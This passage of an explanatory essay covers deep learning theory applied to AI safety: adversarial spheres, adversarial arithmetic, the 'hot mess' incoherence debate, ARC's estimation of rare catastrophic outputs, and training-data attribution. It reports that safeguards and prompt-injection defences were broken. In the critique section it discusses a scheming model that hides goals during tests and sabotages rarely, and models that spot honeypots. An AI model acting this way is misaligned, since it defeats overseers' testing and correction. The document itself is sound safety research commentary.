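Both companies let their theorists publish and keep close ties with universities. Scientists from NTT's group co-wrote five of the nine papers the company presented at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2025, according to NTT Research's *NTT Scientists Present Breakthrough Research on AI Deep Learning at ICLR 2025* (2025). The group also works with Harvard and Princeton, and planned to work with Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who co-wrote the 2020 review of statistical mechanics with the Google Brain theorists. This freedom depends on the employer's plans, as Imbue's change of direction shows.

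The most capable models are harder to access. Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning is unusually easy to study because researchers can record every weight, gradient and training example. The company that trains a model can do this, but outsiders can usually only send requests to the leading closed models. Open models such as Llama provide the final weights, but not the full training data or a record of how the weights changed during training.

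Theorists at small firms must therefore hope that what they learn from small or open models also applies to the most advanced ones. The best reason to expect this is the similarity between networks described in the learning mechanics paper, but networks with similar representations could still behave differently under safety training. To check, someone with access to a leading model would have to repeat the fine-tuning experiments on it.

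## Google's theorists on alignment problems

Theorists at Google could work with leading models that outsiders can barely examine, and from 2018 several of them studied how models fail, starting with an artificial problem in high-dimensional geometry. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had worked on signal propagation and infinitely wide networks, suggested their most disputed idea, that more intelligent systems pursue their goals less consistently. If he is right, advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to carry out a plan against its developers.

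### Errors close to most points

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) looked for a cause of adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that make a model err, in geometry. Most explanations had blamed a flaw in the network's design or training. Gilmer and his co-author Samuel Schoenholz had earlier calculated how deep a network can be and still be trained.

They gave their networks the simple task of deciding which of two spheres a point came from. Each point was in 500 dimensions, so the input was a list of 500 numbers. The spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and about half of the points lay on each. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

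The network still misclassified some points. The team searched for these along the surface of the inner sphere, starting from random points on it. On average, the nearest error they found was only 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small but appreciable error rate has this weakness. If it classifies a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

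Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99, it is 2.33.

The proof uses a 1977 result in geometry that, of all error regions of a given size, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. A cap is the part of the sphere beyond a certain height in one direction. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, and its distribution is close to Gaussian. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104, which is close to most points because their heights are near zero. On a circle, an arc covering 1% of the circumference would be about 1.25 away from a random point on average.

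| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Largest average distance to an error, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance to an error, 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.213 | 0.021 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances came close to this limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure.

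One of the designs showed how a good average can hide errors. The network squares a point's position along each of 500 directions, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the total exceeds 1, it assigns the point to the outer sphere. The network classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

Suppose instead that half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all 500 are wrong. A typical inner point is spread evenly over the directions and gets a total of about 0.8, while a typical outer point gets about 1.35. The network therefore classifies almost every point correctly. But an inner point that lies along a direction whose coefficient is 1.2 gets a total of 1.2, and the network misclassifies it.

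After training on a million points, well over half of the real network's coefficients were outside the correct range, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss, but errors returned after 1,000 steps. This is the paper's most useful warning for safety because developers also train language models to lower an average loss.

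Real images are less uniform than points on a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. A much more robust digit classifier is therefore geometrically possible, and other researchers had already improved robustness without lowering the ordinary error rate.

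Even the sphere problem has a good solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links nearby points. In high dimensions, two random inner points are almost exactly √2 (about 1.41) apart, two outer points are about 1.84 apart, and an inner point is about 1.64 from an outer one. A threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones isolated. This solution is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to classifiers that make an appreciable number of errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents the sphere bound but says it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

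### Simple sums

Five years later, some of the same theorists tested language models. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can reliably add small numbers when someone inserts misleading text into the question. The large Google DeepMind team included Sohl-Dickstein, Jaehoon Lee, Lechao Xiao, Roman Novak and Jeffrey Pennington, who had all worked on signal propagation or infinitely wide networks.

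Google's theorists proposed arithmetic as a testbed for alignment. People often disagree about what an aligned model should do, but they agree that 2 + 2 = 4, so researchers can check the model's behaviour automatically. Text meant to mislead the model can still be as varied as language allows.

Misleading text made every model tested, including Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, get one-digit sums wrong. Getting a model to give a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting it to give any wrong answer. Claude models were the most resistant. Within the PaLM 2 family, larger models did not seem more robust than smaller ones.

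Further training with rewards for correct answers made a model considerably more resistant to misleading texts, as did letting a model revise its answer, but neither removed the weakness. Increasing the training examples from 500 to 30,000 made little difference to the model's resistance to new misleading texts. The models could already do the sums, so their errors showed a lack of reliability rather than ability. The study is less informative about a model's own goals, because the pressure to give a wrong answer came from outside the model.

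Language models still had this general weakness in 2025. That October, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their co-authors, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against malicious instructions and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the best-protected ones took far more effort. Developers have made attacks harder, but as of 2026 no published method guarantees that a large language model will resist them.

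### The hot mess hypothesis

A familiar argument about AI risk holds that a superintelligent system would pursue its goal so effectively that even a small mistake in the goal could be disastrous. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out in an essay that this argument also assumes the system would be "supercoherent", meaning that its behaviour would serve one fixed goal more consistently than any person's or institution's does. He doubted this, because people are intelligent and yet change their minds, contradict themselves and undermine their own plans. In his experience, language models also tend to fail in confused ways that depend on the wording of the request or on chance.

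He therefore proposed the "hot mess" theory: the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. They included Ethan Dyer, who had helped develop Google's theory of scaling laws. Four volunteers listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which gave 60 entries in all. Five volunteers ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. (One person filled two of these 15 roles.)

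As precautions, Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the volunteers his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and had nobody rank it by both intelligence and coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entries that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. Machine learning models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

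The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Part of the reason may be that Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways, asking how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first two because it has only one simple goal, while a person with many interests does badly on the first even if those interests never conflict. The survey may therefore have partly measured how simple an entity's goals are.

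Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and raised several objections to it himself. People might judge a clever animal incoherent because they do not understand its plans. The trend might also reverse at some level of intelligence, and he suggested monitoring for such a reversal as a warning sign. Most importantly, he conceded that a less coherent system could still be more effective. He described effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. A system with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently has an effective capability of 9, while a system with 100 units that applies only half of them coherently has 50.

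Critics mainly objected that a less coherent agent can still be more dangerous. In a 2023 forum discussion of the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter argued that an agent can do more harm as it becomes less coherent if its abilities grow fast enough. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub proposed asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. The objection is sound because people are less coherent than sea anemones by the survey's standard but much more dangerous to other species.

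Sohl-Dickstein also argued that incoherent systems would give more warning of their failures. A supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal might cooperate until the difference mattered, whereas an incoherent one would misbehave visibly throughout its development. This is a reason to expect fewer surprises from incoherent systems, but only if no system fails in both ways.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

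By 2025 Sohl-Dickstein had moved to Anthropic, where he took up the question again with two members of its fellowship programme for safety researchers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced people's opinions of coherence with a statistic. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

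error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two models answer the same ten multiple-choice questions many times. Model A always gives the same wrong answer to one question. On two others, it gives the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. It is always right on the remaining seven. Model B is always right on two questions, and on each of the other eight it gives one particular wrong answer a quarter of the time.

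Both models are wrong 20% of the time. The Brier score, one of the study's error measures, adds 1 for choosing a wrong option and 1 for missing the right one, so both models have an error of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Dividing variance by error gives an error-incoherence of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for Model A and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for Model B.

When a model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of attempts it gets right. The same is true of a test that a program either passes or fails. This matters for interpreting the results, because a model that succeeds in 99% of such attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

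### What the experiments found

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's openly released Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The team also asked models about safety-related attitudes, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

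The researchers collected 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten random sets of worked examples and ran the model three times with each set, so the variance reflects both the choice of examples and chance in the model's output. They checked that about 30 samples were enough for stable averages over a whole test, though not for reliable figures on individual questions.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across all the tasks and leading models. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. On GPQA, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

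This comparison rules out differences between questions as the only explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Uncertainty about an answer may make a model both reason for longer and answer less consistently. The experiment with reasoning budgets, which are settings for how much a model should reason, supports this alternative. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

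The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and those errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, both bias and variance fell with size, but bias fell faster, so error-incoherence rose. For example, if squared bias drops from 0.3 to 0.1 and variance from 0.1 to 0.075, total error falls from 0.4 to 0.175, while error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.43. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on MMLU's hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

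The researchers also built a small system whose goal they knew exactly. They recorded the steps a simple optimiser took towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. In the test, each transformer followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points.

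Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. The transformers always chose their most probable prediction, so the variance came from the different starting points. The result is clear for this task, but the experiment could not show how a model learns a wrong goal, because every training example pointed towards the correct one.

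Ensembling, or combining several attempts, reduced error-incoherence. The team took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. Averaging E attempts divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as statistics predicts. The table applies this rule to models A and B.

| Attempts averaged | Error, model A | Error-incoherence, model A | Error, model B | Error-incoherence, model B |
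|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Averaging removes nearly all of model B's error but very little of model A's, so a developer has a practical reason to find out which kind of error a model makes. However, an AI agent that has deleted a database or sent a payment usually cannot undo the action and average over 31 more attempts.

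### Inconsistent errors and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded more broadly that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The paper and its accompanying blog post soon drew criticism on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI safety. The longest critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to the word "incoherence", the statistic's original name. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot follow a plan, but the statistic describes only the make-up of an agent's errors, however rare they are. An almost perfectly reliable model could still score close to 1, while a rock, which always does the same thing, would score 0.

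The critic also accused the researchers of selectively emphasizing results on model size. Their abstract mentioned several settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. The critic at first overstated this point too, and corrected the post after a commenter showed that some results had no clear direction.

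The most important dispute is over how relevant benchmark errors are to deliberate misbehaviour. A model that answers a physics question wrongly in the same way every time has a high bias, but it probably misunderstands the physics rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The small transformers that missed the lowest point also failed through lack of ability. The researchers believed that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between the training goal and the intended one, so their measurements of bias include little or none of the misalignment that most worries safety researchers.

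Deception is even harder to detect with this statistic. The critic noted that a scheming model, which hides its goals while people are testing it, would give good answers during the test. Even if the model sometimes acted on those goals, the statistic could mislead. If a model deliberately sabotaged a task in one run out of a thousand, always in the same way, and completed it correctly in all the others, its error-incoherence on that task would be 0.999, which looks like pure accident.

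A commenter defended the study by arguing that a system that is very good at achieving its goals but has the wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time. In one earlier experiment, a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin had instead learned to travel to the right, and did so consistently. By this reasoning, a highly variable model is less likely to have a strong hidden goal. The argument works for a goal the model pursues openly in every run, but not for one it pursues only when it expects to succeed. Even the commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

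The forum post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questioned the inference rather than the wording. It argued that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models could also explain the results, so the experiments could not support conclusions about the models. A commenter on the longer critique made a simpler point, that models naturally make more random mistakes on harder tasks. The comparison of long and short attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but the survey and most of the length results do not.

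The safety questions came closest to testing goals. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer in almost every attempt, although the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. This is evidence against a firm, openly stated wish to stay switched on, but what the model writes about itself in a questionnaire may differ from what it does when it controls a computer.

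One of the paper's researchers accepted part of the criticism on the forum, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein later announced changes to the blog post, admitted that parts of it had been "sloppy", and took responsibility for writing it too hastily. *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, a follow-up by another forum user, applied the narrower meaning to the reliability of AI agents on long tasks.

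The early abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR conference listing uses the term "incoherence", while the revised version uses "error-incoherence". The team also changed a heading in the blog post from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and added a paragraph on the limits of the method. The method requires a known right answer, so it cannot easily measure open-ended or hidden goals.

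The revised post keeps some of the original emphasis. It describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, but a caption still says that larger and more intelligent systems are "often more incoherent in their errors". Hägele and colleagues also still treat their results as evidence about how future AI will fail. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the leading models of mid-2025 often failed inconsistently when they reasoned for a long time. By late 2026 those models were more than a year old, and developers had been working hard to make their successors reliable on longer tasks.

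The practical advice from Hägele and colleagues is also more conventional than the debate suggests, and a safety team could accept it without believing that intelligent systems are a "hot mess". The researchers recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it, and to badly chosen training goals. Both produce bias, and the researchers expect bias from badly chosen goals to dominate as models become more capable.

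### How much of this is physics?

*Adversarial Spheres* is the closest of these studies to physics-style theory. It analyses an artificial problem that can be solved exactly or nearly so, using a Gaussian approximation that improves as the number of dimensions grows. Theorists of wide networks use the same approximation for large numbers of neurons. However, the decisive step in the proof is geometric, and the proof would also hold for a classifier that was not a neural network.

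The arithmetic study used no theory of networks, and the main tool of the hot mess paper comes from statistics. Hägele and colleagues used methods familiar from scaling laws to plot bias and variance against model size. Only their explanation of the results strongly resembles physics. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and argue that almost no such systems steadily minimise a fixed loss, so training one to do so should take considerable effort.

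The longest critique answered this with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds some that do. This reply is strong because what matters is which systems training selects, not how common they are among all possible systems. Hägele and colleagues did not test their explanation, and they acknowledge that the mechanism behind their findings is unknown.

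The theorists' scientific habits contributed more than their equations. In his essay, Sohl-Dickstein complains that many ideas about AI risk rest only on long written arguments, and he urges researchers to turn the assumptions into things they can measure. The small optimiser is an example of this approach, because it replaces an argument about goals with a system whose goal is known. Physicists work this way, but so do experimental psychologists and biologists. An alignment researcher could have designed the arithmetic test or measured error-incoherence without knowing anything about infinitely wide networks.

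## Wide-network theory in alignment research

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on an alignment problem that does call for the mathematics of wide networks. It wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model will behave in a certain way, without running the model at all. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for wide networks with random weights, and often needed far less computing than it takes to run the network on many inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.)

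### Failures too rare to sample

A model might behave well on every input its developers try and still do something disastrous in a rare situation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme meant to prevent this. A second AI system, the "catastrophe detector", labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. The developers search for kinds of input that make catastrophic outputs more likely, while training the model to avoid such outputs.

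The scheme depends on knowing the probability of a catastrophe, and random tests are a poor way to measure a small probability. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million tests will reveal no failure 99.9% of the time. Tests are even less reliable if the model can recognise them. In 2026, when ARC announced a contest on the problem, it warned that a highly intelligent system "may not fall for our 'honey pots'", meaning situations that tempt it to misbehave.

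Knowing how the model works could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. For example, the detector might report a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC calculates that estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

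ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network in this way. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC does not expect people to understand that structure. The explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network, provided an algorithm can use it. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of about that length, which would let a mechanistic method match the accuracy of sampling in the same computing time. It also hopes that developers could find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself, which would roughly double the total.

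Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's algorithm passes summary statistics through the network instead of inputs. A network with two inputs shows how. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and two hidden neurons receive the totals

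h₁ = x₁

h₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

Multiplying by weights is the easy step because means and covariances follow exact rules. Both totals are exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 (for h₂, 0.6² + 0.8² = 1), and their covariance is 0.6.

Each total then passes through ReLU, whose average output is the integral of z times the bell curve over positive z:

∫₀^∞ z × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

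The variance is about 0.341, as in the batch normalisation calculation.

For the covariance between the two outputs, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion. This rewrites the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian:

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + …

The constant is the mean that the integral gave. If the correlation between the two totals is c, the remaining terms give

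covariance = 0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

When the algorithm tracks only means and covariances, it keeps just the first term of this series for each pair of neurons. The table compares that term with the exact covariance.

| Correlation between the totals | First term | Exact | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 16% |
| 1 (a neuron with itself) | 0.250 | 0.341 | 27% |

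In a wide network, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, where n is the width. That is 0.0625 at width 256, so the truncation causes little error. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so the same truncation would always make its variance 27% too small. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances exactly. When they removed this correction, along with a related one for the terms just beyond the cut-off, the error no longer shrank as the network widened.

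Suppose that a neuron in the next layer receives the first output minus half of the second. Its total has a mean of 0.399 × 0.5 ≈ 0.199 and, with the truncated covariance, a variance of

0.341 + 0.25 × 0.341 − 0.150 ≈ 0.276

This total is no longer Gaussian, but the algorithm treats it as if it were. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average ReLU output is μ times the probability of a positive total, plus σ times the height of the standard bell curve at μ/σ. Here that is

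0.199 × 0.648 + 0.525 × 0.371 ≈ 0.324

The true value is 0.261, so the estimate is 24% too high. A sum of two outputs is far from Gaussian, while a sum of 256 is usually close.

The algorithm can correct for what remains by tracking higher cumulants. Third cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is, and there is one for every combination of three neurons. For a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order K gives an average squared error of about 1/n^K. At width 256, the full table of third cumulants has nearly 17 million entries, so the fastest version stores it as products of smaller tables.

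To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the cost is of order

n²/ε²

Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest version needs only

n/ε²

when the depth is fixed and ε² is no larger than about 1/n². For example, a squared error of 1/n² at width 256 requires 65,536 samples, or about 4.3 billion multiplications per layer. Covariance propagation (K = 2) multiplies 256-by-256 matrices twice per layer, which takes about 34 million. These counts ignore constant factors, which can be large. The proofs also assume polynomial activation functions, although the experiments mostly used ReLU.

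### One network or the average of many

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin also start from a Gaussian and correct it in powers of 1/n, but they fix the input and average over a network's possible random weights, while ARC fixes the weights and averages over the inputs. Physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and a calculation for one set of weights "quenched".

The small network's second-layer weights were 1 and −0.5, which gave an average total of 0.199. If a theorist instead averages over random weights with mean zero, the average total is 0, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The zero average is correct for the whole collection of networks but useless to a company that wants to know about the one network it will release.

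ARC averages over random weights at the end to measure its typical error. Its guarantee therefore applies to typical random networks, and the error on an unusual one could be much larger.

### Results at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256, and took the average of about 17 billion samples as the right answer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of their algorithm had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was usually 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases more than 100 times lower. With eight, the algorithm was less accurate than sampling once it tracked fourth cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

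The results for rare events matter more for safety. The team replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's summed input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. The algorithm used about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would miss 99% of the time, its typical error was below 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that accuracy. The algorithm beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

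A large total in one neuron of a random network is an unusually convenient rare event to estimate, because it lies in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, however, has learned a specific combination of signals that the low-order cumulants could fail to capture. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular high-order deviations may become much more important in trained networks. ARC hopes that some form of "advice", updated at each training step, could identify which ones the algorithm should track, but has not yet shown how.

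ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, is still missing and would be much harder. ARC aims to train a model directly on the calculated loss, so that training could account for a dangerous event that never occurred in a sample. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

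The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs. A Gaussian has one, as do some games and simulations, but ordinary text does not. The algorithm saves arithmetic operations, but it often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC made little effort to optimise the code for the hardware.

### A contest on deeper networks

Depth is the method's main weakness even for random weights. Sampling error does not grow with depth, while Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error grows as

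(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers. This is the depth-to-width ratio that controls the corrections in the book by Roberts and Yaida. ARC was confident that better methods existed, and in 2026 it set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, to find them.

Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average outputs within a computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. The warm-up networks had 8 layers of width 256. The organisers raised the depth to 32 layers for the first prize round, which opened in June, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

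AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. The conjectured formula can be used to estimate how much difference this makes.

| Test | Width | Layers | Depth-to-width ratio | Expected squared error for K = 3, relative to ARC's four-layer test |
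|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's four-layer test | 256 | 4 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 0.031 | 8 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 | 512 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | 1 |

Phase 1 therefore tested the method where, according to the theory, it should do badly, and Phase 2 returned to the ratio at which ARC had already succeeded. This is a sensible way to encourage research on cumulant methods, but if they won Phase 2, that would not show that they suit deep networks in general.

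In *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. Tracking third cumulants gave a 46-fold gain at 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32 layers, where the calculation became unstable. Fourth cumulants needed more than 122 gigabytes of memory at 32 layers. The best published entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs or used the weights to identify neurons that were always on or off, then used their computing on the other neurons.

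In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026), Keenan Pepper of AE Studio investigated why estimation without sampling failed. Pepper built an estimator that combines approximate cumulants with learned corrections and never runs the network. Its squared error was about four times that of quasi-Monte Carlo with the same number of operations. When Pepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the error fell to about a fifth of quasi-Monte Carlo's. These statistics would therefore have been enough to beat sampling if the estimator had kept them accurate through 32 layers. The full table of third cumulants would have helped, but calculating it would have taken at least 1.4 times the whole compute budget.

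One entry, from Team Puffi, did improve on ARC's method in deep networks. In an August update to the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that the team's estimator replaces the fourth cumulants with a compact approximation. At 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method but still eight times that of the best sampling rule.

Cumulants have done much better in Phase 2. 504aldo, a one-person team near tenth place in September, estimated in *Everything we tried* that they beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the new networks. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo compressed the contributions from earlier layers and approximated the fourth cumulants with a single number per layer. These are one contestant's measurements on public test networks, and submissions remain open until 17 October 2026.

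ARC also wanted to find out how far language models could advance this kind of research. Anthropic's Claude wrote all of 504aldo's code, and Pepper credits Claude Opus 5 with writing the text of his paper. ARC offers separate prizes for the ideas it learns most from. It is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, so a mechanistic entry could win one of these prizes even with a worse score.

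### What ARC took from the company theorists

ARC developed cumulant propagation separately from Meta, although its expansion resembles the one in the book by Roberts and Yaida. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced the method in 2022 in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, where they applied it to arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications. They were asking more generally how to make a reasonable estimate when a proof is out of reach.

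For neural networks, Wu and colleagues build mainly on work from outside the company theory teams. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU output in 1999. In a 2022 physics journal paper, Kirsten Fischer and colleagues passed cumulants through networks and used them to train small image classifiers. Oren Wright and colleagues derived the covariance series in 2024. ARC added, among other things, higher orders, the exact treatment of repeated neurons and the proof that the error shrinks with width.

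ARC's paper cites Google Brain's work on Gaussian processes, the neural tangent kernel and the Roberts and Yaida book mostly to distinguish its question from theirs. ARC did use one of the company theorists' results, the critical equations of Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues, to choose initial weights for a test of the tanh activation function. That test only checked that the algorithm worked with an activation function other than ReLU, and the main experiments used the older He initialisation, so ARC could have obtained its central result without signal propagation theory.

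The contestant 504aldo went through about 25 papers, including work on finite-width corrections and Tensor Programs, and found no method to use. Most of the finite-width theory averages over the weights, which makes the third cumulants vanish by symmetry. Work on fixed weights generally stopped at covariances. The depth-to-width ratio is the most useful idea the two programmes share, but Wu and colleagues base their version on their own rough error analysis and on experiments.

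### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The neural tangent kernel is more directly useful in safety research because it can help trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it. If a model deceives a user, for instance, its developers would want to know which examples led it to do so. They could test an example's effect by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the two versions, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs.

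TRAK, which Sung Min Park, Kristian Georgiev and three colleagues introduced at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, estimates how a network's output would change if some training examples were missing, without retraining the network. It treats the trained network as a linear function of small changes to its weights. Each example's gradient then serves as a fixed list of features, and the inner product of two examples' gradients is the neural tangent kernel at the trained weights. The method assumes only that this linear model describes the effect of removing examples, so the kernel may have changed since the random start.

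A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK compresses it with random projections to perhaps a few thousand numbers. For a classifier, the core of the score that training example i receives for a new input x is

score = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i × (1 − p_i)

where φ(x) and φ_i are the compressed gradients, Φ is the table of all the training gradients, and p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i. TRAK averages its estimates over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

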